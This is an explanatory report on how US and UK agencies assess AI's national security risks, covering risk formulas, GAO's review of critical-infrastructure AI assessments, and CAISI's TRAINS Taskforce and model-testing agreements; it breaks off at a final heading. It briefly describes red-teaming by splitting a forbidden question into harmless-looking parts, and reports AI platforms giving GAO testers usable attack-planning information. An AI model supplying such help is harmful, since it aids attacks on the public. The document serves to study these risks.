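# How governments coordinate to measure the national security and public safety effects of AI

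## What governments are trying to measure, and how threats were assessed before AI

Several governments now test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to learn how they could affect national security and public safety. Private companies build most of these models to sell, and a model that can write software and explain chemistry attracts many customers. The same model may also find flaws in a power company's control software, or explain a step that a would-be poisoner could not work out alone. Before a company releases such a model, officials have to find out quickly whether it can do these things and whether that matters.

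The knowledge governments need is spread across companies and agencies. A company's engineers know how to get the most out of their model but not which facts about weapon design are secret, and the people who do know may not tell them. In the United States, the Department of Energy's laboratories employ the nuclear weapons scientists, health agencies employ specialists in dangerous diseases, and intelligence agencies watch the states and groups that might want to attack. Access to the models can also be uneven. In 2026 the US company Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Axios (2026) reported that the National Security Agency had access to it, as did CAISI, the testing centre at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but that CISA, the civilian agency for cyber defence, did not. Access is also of little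 use without a way to measure what a model can do. In an expert survey that Cybersecurity Dive covered, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that a government with no benchmarks of its own has to accept claims about capability without being able to check them.

Some of the answers are new, such as the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group that CAISI convenes. But governments assessed threats long before they tested AI models, and they use much of the same vocabulary for AI.

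### Threat assessment

A threat assessment is a judgement of what an adversary is able to do and what it intends to do. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) distinguishes an adversary, which may intend harm without being capable of it, from a threat, which has both the intent and the capability. The US intelligence agencies' annual assessment for 2026, as reported by ExecutiveGov, covers both. On capability, the agencies estimated that the number of missiles threatening the United States could grow from more than 3,000 to over 16,000 by 2035. On intent, they judged that the countries building these missiles would "likely" try to learn about US plans for missile defence.

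The word "likely" has a fixed meaning in US intelligence assessments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set it in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts who express a probability in words must choose from seven levels, each with two permitted wordings.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
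| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts also state their confidence in a judgement, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it rather than on how likely the event is. An analyst can think an attack unlikely but have little confidence in that view because the sources are few or old. To keep readers from confusing confidence with likelihood, ODNI forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. Confidence levels have worked less well than degrees of likelihood. The 2007 version of the directive required analysts to give a confidence level but did not define the levels, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies used them inconsistently.

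Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has applied one of these standard words to AI. In the assessment behind *UK critical systems at increased risk from ‘digital divide’ created by AI*, it judged that, up to 2027, AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient. This judgment covers attackers and AI in general, so it is more useful to a minister setting a budget than to an official deciding whether next month's model is more dangerous than the last one.

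### Risk assessment

A risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. DHS treats risk as a function of three inputs. For a deliberate attack, threat (T) is the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, which depends on intent and capability. Vulnerability (V) is the likelihood that the attack succeeds if someone attempts it. Consequence (C) is the effect, which analysts commonly measure in human, economic, mission and psychological terms. The simplest version multiplies them:

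Risk = T × V × C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 0.1 chance that somebody attempts a certain attack on a city, that an attempt has a 0.02 chance of succeeding, and that a successful attack causes 10,000 casualties. Then the risk is 0.1 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 20 expected casualties a year. This is a long-run average, since the attack would cause no casualties in almost every year and 10,000 about once in 500 years. For several kinds of attack, analysts add up the results. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* gives the sum for biological weapons as R = Σ pᵢE(Cᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that someone uses pathogen i and E(Cᵢ) is the expected consequence if they do.

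A more capable AI model could change all three inputs. If it helps attackers avoid mistakes, V might rise from 0.02 to 0.04, doubling the expected casualties to 40. If people who had the intent but not the skill now think the attack is worth trying, T might also double, bringing the expected casualties to 80. If the model helps them choose a deadlier weapon, C rises. A defender can also lower V by using the same model to find and repair weaknesses. A model affects intent least directly, and testing it won't show how many people want to attack a city.

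The example also shows why the multiplication can mislead. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted T, V and C as a way of breaking risk into parts, but rejected T × V × C as a tool for calculating terrorism risk because the three inputs are not independent. An attacker who expects to succeed is more likely to try, and one who sees a barrier go up around one building may choose the building next door, which DHS calls threat shifting. Using an average chance of success can also mislead, because a model's effect depends on which attackers it helps. The invented 0.02 might come from two groups: a skilled one with a 0.01 yearly chance of trying and a 0.2 chance of success, and an unskilled one with a 0.09 chance of trying and no chance of success. If a model adds two percentage points to the skilled group's chance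 of success, expected casualties rise from 20 to 22. If it adds the same two points to the unskilled group's chance, they rise to 38.

People who assess floods don't face these problems. They have long records of river levels, engineers can calculate whether a levee will hold, and rivers do not respond strategically to higher levees. The National Research Council rated DHS's models of natural hazards as near the state of the art, but noted that uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 10, or more, is not unusual even in mature risk assessments. A doubling from 20 to 40 would fall within that uncertainty. DHS's estimates of the terrorism threat were weaker still, because they came from whichever experts were available, a process the council called ad hoc. The Federal Emergency Management Agency cut the weight of threat in some of its grant formulas from 0.20 to 0.10 so that its rankings would depend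 less on assumptions about attacks. The council, writing before the question arose for AI, described how to model new kinds of threat as a large, unsolved question.

Many governments and companies plot likelihood against impact on a grid instead of multiplying the two. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) still works from the likelihood and impact of threat events (ERM is enterprise risk management). The best-known national grid is in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an internal security assessment. For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version after excluding very unlikely ones. They then score its impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, where an impact of 1 is minor and 5 is catastrophic. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026)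 gives the likelihood bands as below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Officials assess malicious risks over two years and all others over five, because malicious threats change faster. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, assessors estimate the likelihood of a malicious risk from the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability.

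Both scales are coarse for rare disasters. In the invented example, a successful attack has a 0.2% chance each year, which is below the lowest range on the American list of words. Over two years the chance is about 0.4%, which scores 2 on the British grid. If a new AI model doubled that chance to 0.8%, the score would still be 2.

British officials class AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change, and assess it by a separate method instead of placing it on that grid. They also require the owners of other risks to show how AI makes those risks worse. In February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government kept all risks under review and that AI was already in the register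 as a chronic risk.

### The vocabulary of AI testing

Testing a model calls for some terms that the older methods lack. The numbers in these examples are also invented.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether or not anyone intends to use it that way. An evaluator might give a model ten programs that each contain a known security flaw and count how many flaws it finds. The capability belongs to a product that millions of people may use, whereas in a threat assessment it belongs to an adversary, such as a state with missiles.

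Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. A model that finds two of ten software flaws when simply asked might find seven with a debugger and fifty attempts. A low score can therefore mean either that the model is weak or that the evaluators did not try hard enough.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to prevent misuse. The developer might train a model to refuse questions about making nerve agents, add a filter to block answers the model gives anyway, and close the accounts of people who keep asking. Evaluators have to state whether they tested with the safeguards on or off, because a result with them on applies to the product the public gets, while a result with them off applies to what a person could get from the model by defeating its safeguards or stealing it.

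In red-teaming, experts look for a system's weaknesses by trying to get harmful output or behaviour from it. For example, a chemist might pose as a teacher and split a forbidden question into ten that look harmless.

Uplift is how much better people do a dangerous task with a model than with the other resources they have. To measure it, researchers might give 20 novices a search engine and another 20 the search engine plus the model, then set both groups a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. If four people in the first group finish and ten in the second, the uplift is 30 percentage points. A model can score very well on an exam but give no uplift if people could already find the answers easily.

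### From a test result to public harm

If a model finds a serious flaw in industrial control software during a test, an official needs separate evidence for each of several other claims before concluding that the public is less safe.

1. The model would do the same against real systems, which are messier than a test and may have people watching them.
2. People who mean harm can get at the ability. This depends on who may use the model and whether its safeguards hold, and red-teaming helps to find out.
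3. The model gives them something that they could not easily get elsewhere, which is the question of uplift.
4. The lack of that skill was what held them back. If they also need money, materials or an insider, a better model may change little.
5. Some of them try. Here the evidence comes from intelligence, and testing the model adds nothing.
6. The attack gets past the defences, and the defenders have not used the same model to repair the flaw first.
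7. The damage is large enough to matter.

Most published testing supports the start of this chain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that it is still difficult to get from test results to real-world harm. Real tasks often have vague goals and results that are hard to score, and most assessments examine a single model rather than many models and people acting together. The paper also criticizes the companies' assessments for often neglecting how much a model helps a person, even with cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that analyzing only capability often misses how attackers behave, whom they target and the exact path to harm.

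That second paper's remedy is for analysts to pick a plausible scenario, break the chain from the AI model's ability to the harm into measurable steps, and give each step a number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this to cyberattacks. It estimates the risk without AI, then with AI, and works out how much of the increase came from each factor. The method is close to the DHS formula with more steps, and it has the same weakness, since many of the numbers are expert judgements. But people can check it afterwards, because if the risk model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses do not change, something in the risk model is wrong.

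Developers also write such scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company whose scenarios cover state and non-state actors and distinguish high-skill actors from low-skill ones. But companies usually lack secret intelligence about which of those actors exist and what they have already tried.

A failed test can be more informative than a passed one. If a model cannot perform a step needed to cause a particular harm, even when evaluators try hard to elicit it, then the model cannot carry out that path to harm, whatever attackers intend. This conclusion depends on how thorough the elicitation was, and it no longer applies once someone gives the model better tools or trains it further.

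### Identifying, measuring and managing an effect

Government work on these questions involves three tasks, and the same agency rarely does all of them well.

Identifying an effect means noticing that it could exist and describing it. This may require someone with a security clearance, because only a person who knows the difficult step in building a weapon can recognise an explanation of it in a model's output. It also takes imagination, because new kinds of attack will not appear in a list of past ones.

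Measuring an effect means putting a value on it, by testing the model or estimating a probability. This requires computing power, access to the model and skill in elicitation, which AI engineers are more likely to have than weapons scientists. It also requires agreement on what counts as a good test, which cybersecurity still lacked by mid-2026. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) found no widely accepted framework for judging how well AI systems attack or defend, or for tracking how those abilities change.

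Managing an effect means deciding what to do about it. DHS lists four choices for any risk: accept it, avoid it, transfer it to someone else or control it. The developer of an AI model might delay its release, strengthen its safeguards or limit who gets access, and a government might warn the owners of vulnerable systems or decide to do nothing. These choices depend on legal authority or a company's willingness to cooperate, and an agency that can measure an effect precisely may have neither. Officials can also restrict a model because of a danger that has been identified but not yet measured.

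## Critical infrastructure: the traditional method applied to AI

In October 2023 President Biden ordered US agencies to assess the risks of AI to power, water, finance and other essential services. The agencies used ordinary risk assessment, and none measured how large the risks were. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed their work in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024).

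### Who made the assessments

Under US law, infrastructure is critical if losing it would do serious damage to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy divides it into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead agency that knows the industry and works with its companies. The Treasury leads for finance, the Department of Energy for energy and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. Executive Order 14110 gave the nine lead agencies about 90 days, until 29 January 2024, to report to the Department of Homeland Security on the risks of AI in their sectors and ways to reduce them. After that they had to report every year.

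CISA, which is part of DHS, coordinated the work. It held a workshop with the lead agencies in November 2023 and gave them a template with sections for their method, the uses of AI in the sector, the risks and the remedies. It also gave them three categories of risk:

- Attackers might use AI, for example to write messages that trick an employee into revealing how a plant works.
- Attackers might target an AI system that a plant relies on and manipulate it into doing harm.
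- An AI system might fail with no attacker involved, because somebody designed or installed it badly.

This is broader than most testing of frontier models, which focuses on how much a model could help an attacker. A grid operator can't use such a test to find out whether its forecasting software will fail.

The agencies reviewed published literature and consulted industry. Of the 18 industry councils that answered GAO's questionnaire, 17 said their lead agency had asked for their views. DHS received 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections. CISA, which issued the template, led nine of those 17 areas.

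### What GAO found

GAO took six activities from federal guidance on risk assessment, checked the list with experts inside and outside GAO, and compared all 17 assessments with it. An assessment fully met an activity if it covered every element of that activity, and partly met it if it covered at least one but not all.

| Activity | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
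| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify remedies | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match remedies to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

GAO also published counts for each sector, and these add up to the same totals: 48 full, 25 partial and 29 missing.

The agencies named about 150 beneficial uses of AI, and all but one assessment listed remedies, such as backup systems and a kill switch for an AI system that an attacker has taken over. The agencies were much better at listing uses and remedies than at explaining which remedy addressed which risk. One assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not say what they were.

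Most of the assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and impacts. Only one gave the likelihood of a risk, and none measured both likelihood and impact, which is what GAO meant by the level of risk. A minister or member of Congress could not have used the 17 assessments to judge whether AI was a bigger danger to water than to finance, or whether a remedy was worth its cost.

GAO did not say which findings applied to which sector, because the assessments could be sensitive, but readers can work out some of them from its counts by sector. The assessment of government facilities has no partial marks and four missing activities, so it must be the one that identified neither risks nor remedies. Finance and water must be the two with an incomplete account of their method. The nine assessments from CISA each met three activities in full and also failed to evaluate the level of risk, so a lack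 of cyber expertise in other departments can't explain the gap.

No agency completed the three activities that required estimating likelihood, evaluating the level of risk or matching remedies to risks, partly because DHS had not asked for those steps in its guidance. The agencies also complained about the 90-day deadline and the shortage of data on how their sectors used AI.

### What happened to the assessments and the recommendation

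CISA analyzed the first round of assessments together, and DHS drew on that analysis for the safety guidelines it issued to infrastructure owners in April 2024. In August 2024 CISA sent the lead agencies a better template, in which it asked them to match remedies to particular uses of AI and to express risks as percentages or rankings. GAO found that the new version still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk.

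GAO therefore recommended that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps in its guidance and share the updated version with every lead agency. DHS agreed in December 2024 and promised a way to score consequence and likelihood. It expected to finish by 31 March 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required the annual AI assessments. A 2021 law still requires lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors in general. In March 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, which put federal infrastructure policy under review, and DHS paused related work. GAO still listed its recommendation as open in 2026. As of February that year, DHS expected to complete it by 31 March 2027, two years later than it first promised.

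Meanwhile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), DHS ended its legal framework for confidential talks between agencies and infrastructure companies in March 2025, and the policy documents that the new order called for were still not available a year later. Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* that CISA had set up new councils for such talks by July 2026.

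Some lead agencies also have few staff for this work. Agriculture officials told GAO that their homeland security office had nobody assigned full time to its lead-agency duties and no money appropriated for them, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Urges USDA and FDA to Step Up Food Sector Cyber Preparedness* (2026). The delay extends beyond AI. DHS had 507 open GAO recommendations in July 2026, according to Edwards (2026) in *GAO Urges DHS to Address Cybersecurity, Disaster Response Recommendations*.

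### Why the estimates were hard to make

Better guidance would have made the agencies write down a likelihood, but it's much less clear that they could have found a good one.

Part of the problem is that an agency has to describe an event before it can estimate how likely it is, and a list of AI uses doesn't describe events. "Attacks using AI", for example, is a category that covers events with very different likelihoods. The chance that a fraudulent email written with a chatbot will reach a bank this year is close to 100%, but the chance that an attack using AI will stop card payments across the country for a week is far smaller.

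Past events are also scarce, and CISA officials told GAO that the lack of historical data might continue. Even if a particular kind of attack had a 26% chance of hitting a sector each year, the sector would have about a one in 20 chance of going ten years without one, so a ten-year record with no attacks rules out very little. If only the last three years are relevant, because earlier AI models were too weak to help attackers, the annual chance could be as high as 63% by the same reasoning.

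Smaller attacks happen often enough that they can be counted. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Reported cases in the US food and agriculture sector rose 77%, from 167 in 2023 to 295 in 2025, according to MeriTalk. But AI's contribution can't be determined from that rise, because the number of attackers and the quality of defences change too. The figures are also of little use for estimating the risk of a rare attack that would leave shops without food.

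The assessments also go out of date quickly. The 17 that GAO read describe AI as the agencies understood it in January 2024, when many of the uses they listed were only possibilities. If DHS keeps to its latest date, the improved guidance will arrive more than three years after that. An official who wants to know what attackers can do with AI needs much newer information, whereas a flood engineer can still use a three-year-old levee survey.

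The hardest problem is estimating how much damage a model's abilities could lead to in a sector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 20 serious attempts a year on a country's water companies. They get into the office network in 10% of attempts, and from there they reach the pumps 5% of the time. When they reach the pumps, staff fail to restore the supply by hand within a day in 10% of cases. The expected number of outages longer than a day is 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or one per century.

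Suppose a test shows that a new model is twice as good at finding flaws in office software. If that doubles the attackers' chance of getting in, the figure rises to 0.02. If the model also raises their chance of reaching the pumps from 5% to 20%, the figure rises to 0.08. If the companies then train their staff so that manual recovery fails in only 2% of cases, it falls to 0.016. The same model could therefore increase outages eightfold or by 60%, depending on facts about water companies that no test of the model would reveal.

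Intelligence analysts may have a view on how many attacks will be attempted, model testers can say something about whether attackers would get in, and the companies that run the infrastructure know their pumps and staff. In 2024 there was no agreed way to combine what each group knows. GAO met the same difficulty in 2026, when its investigators covertly tested four AI platforms. *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (MeriTalk, 2026) reported that the investigators obtained usable information for attack scenarios, including one against the electrical grid, but that the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond that information.

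### The same difficulty before AI

DHS had struggled to rank infrastructure long before it asked about AI. After the attacks of September 2001, it tried to list the country's most important facilities. The Congressional Research Service recounts that the list grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and that the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks listed alongside nuclear plants and dams. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one item, while New York City entered its subway stations separately. Officials were only trying to agree on which losses would matter most, not to estimate how likely those losses were.

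DHS tried to estimate the likelihood of biological attacks in its first bioterrorism risk assessment, which it completed in January 2006 and asked the National Research Council to review. According to the National Academies' summary of the council's 2008 report, the reviewers found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, needlessly complicated probability models, and far more detail than the available data could support. They also objected that DHS had not modelled terrorists as intelligent adversaries who react to what defenders do.

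An example, again with invented numbers, shows why that last objection matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that terrorists use pathogen A, which would cause 10,000 casualties, and a 1% chance that they use pathogen B, which would cause 8,000. The expected total is 100 + 80 = 180 casualties a year. A vaccine then cuts the casualties from an attack with A to 1,000. If the analyst keeps the probabilities the same, the expected total falls to 10 + 80 = 90, and the vaccine seems to halve the risk. But terrorists who hear about the vaccine may switch to B. If they all do, the chance of an attack with B rises to 2%, the expected total is 160, and the vaccine has removed only a ninth of the risk.

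Assessors can easily make the same mistake with AI. If one company strengthens its safeguards, some attackers will give up and others will switch to another company's model, so counting only the attacks blocked on the first model will overstate the benefit.

DHS received the council's draft in January 2008 and wrote a technical review of it (DHS 2008). When the final report came out in September, DHS said publicly that it valued the advice. It said it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions of the assessment, which left the department to decide which recommendations qualified.

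DHS's bioterrorism assessment gave more numerical detail than its evidence supported, while the lead agencies' AI assessments erred the other way and gave almost no numbers. In both cases the assessors had very few attacks to learn from. If DHS responds to GAO by adding a likelihood field to its template, the lead agencies could start giving estimates for AI that their evidence doesn't support.

### How the UK handles the problem

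The UK requires officials to estimate the likelihood of most national risks in the National Security Risk Assessment, the internal document behind the National Risk Register. Most US lead agencies, by contrast, left the likelihood blank. UK officials score one reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, so they all estimate the chance of the same event. With a broad category like "attacks using AI", each official could be estimating the chance of a different event.

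AI itself, as a chronic risk, gets no such score, so the UK has no advantage over the US on this point. But the owners of other risks have to take AI into account. The owner of a scenario about a cyberattack on the electricity network, for example, would start from the existing estimate and ask how AI changes it. That is easier than assessing the risks of AI across a whole sector with no earlier figure to start from, as agencies had to do under Executive Order 14110.

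The British scale is still too coarse to measure the change well. If AI raises the chance of the electricity attack from 4% to 6%, the score goes up because the chance has crossed the 5% boundary. If AI then raises the chance to 24%, the score stays the same even though the chance has quadrupled. A worst-case scenario can also go out of date, because officials leave out very unlikely events when they write it, and a more capable model might make one of those events plausible.

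The US may get its own risk register. *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, BillTrack50's summary of Trump's March 2025 order, lists a National Risk Register due within 240 days, a deadline that passed in November 2025. The White House text of the order also directs officials to recommend moving from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed one. A risk-informed approach depends heavily on the estimates of likelihood that the lead agencies could not provide.

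### Whether the method is worth keeping

Sector risk assessment is worth keeping mainly because it covers consequences and defences. In the water example, training staff to run the pumps by hand reduced expected outages from 0.08 to 0.016 a year, whichever model the attackers used. A lead agency can find that remedy, but an AI tester probably can't. The method also covers badly installed AI and attacks on AI systems, which could disrupt a sector even if frontier models gave attackers no help. Some remedies are worth having even when the likelihood of an AI failure isn't known exactly. For example, a backup control room is also useful after a storm.

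The argument against the traditional method is that it produced no usable measure of AI's effect. Without a baseline, an agency can't tell whether a new model has made its sector less safe, or compare remedies when it can fund only one. The reports also came out once a year at best, so an official making a decision about a model due for release the next month would have found nothing about it in them.

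Completing GAO's six activities would not by itself fix this. GAO checked whether an assessment included a likelihood, not whether that likelihood was sound, so an agency could complete all six by guessing. GAO also defines likelihood in two ways, as the probability that a threat is capable of exploiting a weakness and as the probability that an event occurs. These can differ, because an attacker who is capable of breaking into a water company may never try.

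The traditional method seems worth keeping for what it does well, provided that nobody expects it to measure AI models. Lead agencies could describe a few specific scenarios, as the British do, and give a wide range for each step instead of a single figure. When testers find that a new model is better at one of those steps, the agency would revise only the range for that step. This would work only if the testers knew which steps mattered to the sector and the agency could see the test results, some of which are classified.

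## The TRAINS Taskforce and the US centre that convenes it

On 20 November 2024 the US government set up the TRAINS Taskforce to bring AI testers together with officials who specialise in particular dangers. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, chairs it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the members are to "identify, measure, and manage" the effects of advanced AI on national security and public safety. NIST listed nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as the main domains, though not the only ones.

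### What each member brings

The founding members came from Commerce and four other departments. The Department of Defense sent its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which brings AI into the armed forces, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret US networks. The Department of Homeland Security sent CISA, the agency that had coordinated the infrastructure assessments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and carries out medical research, represented the health department.

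The Department of Energy brought ten of its national laboratories into the taskforce. Its version of the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), lists them as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three that design US nuclear weapons.

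NIST said the members would lend expertise, equipment and other resources, and work together on new tests, joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. It did not say what each would contribute, but their ordinary work suggests some possibilities. A weapons designer can write questions whose answers are secret. An NIH biologist can tell whether plausible laboratory instructions would work. CISA's staff know which software water companies run, so they can tell whether a flaw that a model finds would matter to those companies. CAISI supplies expertise in elicitation and deals with the developers.

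The announcement doesn't give the taskforce a budget, a deadline or any power over developers. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported that its future was uncertain, because Donald Trump had just won the presidency and intended to repeal the order under which President Biden's officials had created CAISI. The taskforce survived, and in May 2026 NIST said it had more than 10 member agencies. It's hard to tell how much the group had grown, because NIST didn't name the new members and the size of the founding group depends on how agencies are counted. There were five founding members counting whole departments, but more if the NSA, CISA and NIH are counted separately.

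### The memorandum of October 2024

NIST described the taskforce as a way to carry out a national security memorandum on AI that Biden had issued the month before. In that memorandum, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, Biden divided the testing of frontier models mainly by whether the tests would be classified. CAISI would be the main contact for developers and would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act on their own. The NSA would develop rapid classified tests of how much a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear and radiological risks, with facilities for both classified and unclassified tests.

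Biden moved more cautiously on classified tests for chemical and biological weapons. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI first had to write a plan for them within 210 days. The plan was meant partly to prevent anyone from mistaking a test or simulation for work on an offensive weapon.

Since several agencies would be testing AI systems, Biden also set rules for sharing the results. Any agency that tested one had to send CAISI its results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If an agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, CAISI would be responsible for telling the developer. CAISI and the Energy Department would each report to the president at least once a year on what they had found, whether anything needed fixing and how good their test methods were.

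The shortest deadline for this testing work was 120 days, so every deadline fell after Trump took office in January 2025. Trump left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months, then rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

The new memorandum is mostly about how national security agencies buy and use AI. Trump told the Secretary of War (his administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) to work on standard methods for testing AI, acting through the NSA's director and alongside the Director of National Intelligence. They had 120 days, until 3 October 2026. He also told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with AI companies, which could include joint red-teaming. The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary and does not mention CAISI or the taskforce.

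Nothing in the public text replaces the 30-day rule or CAISI's role as the channel to developers, though a classified annex due in early September could contain something similar. Agencies are no longer publicly instructed to share results with CAISI, but they can still choose to, and the taskforce gives them a place to do it.

The new memorandum also covers civil liberties in less detail. Biden had asked that unclassified tests cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) objected that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to respect constitutional rights when they use AI.

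### From agreement to feedback

Public documents describe the tests only in outline. A test starts with an agreement between CAISI and the developer, because no US law requires developers to hand over their models. CAISI signed the first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It signed three more in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

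The developer then gives CAISI access to the model. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

Evaluators from other agencies may join CAISI's staff for the test. The May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can ask questions they could not send to a company's ordinary servers. The fullest public account of such a facility is in Biden's memorandum, which described what he wanted the Energy Department to build. The facility would have automated tests that staff updated regularly, an interface for human red-teaming, and legal and technical arrangements for moving a company's model in quickly and securely. Evaluators would finish their first assessment within 30 days of receiving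 a model. They would test it as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training to improve its performance. Trump has since replaced the memorandum, so it is only a rough guide to what evaluators do now.

Agencies give their feedback through the taskforce, and NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements". Only one example of this stage is public, from June 2026, when Anthropic was trying to get two models back on the market after the Commerce Department had in effect taken them offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites an unnamed US official as saying that CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic its changes were not good enough, and that the company then made more. Anthropic had little choice but to act on the feedback, since its models were off the market.

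NIST described the agreements of 2024 and 2026 rather differently.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before release, with further assessment afterwards |
| Safeguards | No mention | Developers often reduce or remove them for tests |
| Classified testing | No mention | The agreements support it |
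| Partners | UK AISI, on feedback to developers | Evaluators from across the US government |
| Purpose | Research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | National security testing, and understanding of international AI competition |

Neither announcement includes the text of an agreement, so some of these differences may be in how the agreements were publicized rather than in how they work. The first announcement also came out three months before the taskforce existed. In May 2026, NIST added that it had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions and Trump's AI Action Plan. This seems to mean the deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which case the 2024 terms no longer apply. However, Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* took the renegotiated deals to be those with the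 three new companies.

### "More than 40" evaluations

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, including some of advanced models that their developers had not released. That is about two a month if the count starts with the agreements of August 2024. The evaluations of unreleased models suggest that developers do hand over models early, which was in doubt when the scheme began.

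The figure is hard to interpret beyond that. NIST did not say what counts as one evaluation, so a team that tested ten models for four dangers each could report either 10 evaluations or 40. It also did not say how many took place before release and how many after, which models, developers and agencies were involved, how long the agencies had, or how often the safeguards were off. Nor did it say how many evaluations led a developer to change something, which matters more for public safety than the total.

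CAISI has published some of its work, notably its tests of Chinese models, and outsiders can examine the methods in those reports. It has decent reasons to withhold the rest. If it listed the unreleased models that are best at hacking, thieves would know which ones to steal. Developers would also stop sharing models if CAISI revealed their plans.

Totals by danger and outcome would reveal much less. CAISI could say, for example, that it had tested 15 models for cyberattack ability before release and recommended changes to six. GAO published similar totals for the infrastructure assessments.

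### A new name and mission

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that others had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation.

CAISI remained inside NIST, kept its voluntary agreements with developers and still led unclassified evaluations. But Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Biden's list had also included systems that act on their own and risks to civil rights. Lutnick named the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies and the White House science office as partners, but not NIH.

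He also asked CAISI to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and to look for backdoors, which are hidden ways for a system's maker to access or control it. CAISI would also represent the United States abroad against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. This last task fits poorly with the others, because a foreign government may reasonably wonder whether an organisation that argues against regulation would publish a finding that supported it.

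### Four days, then three months

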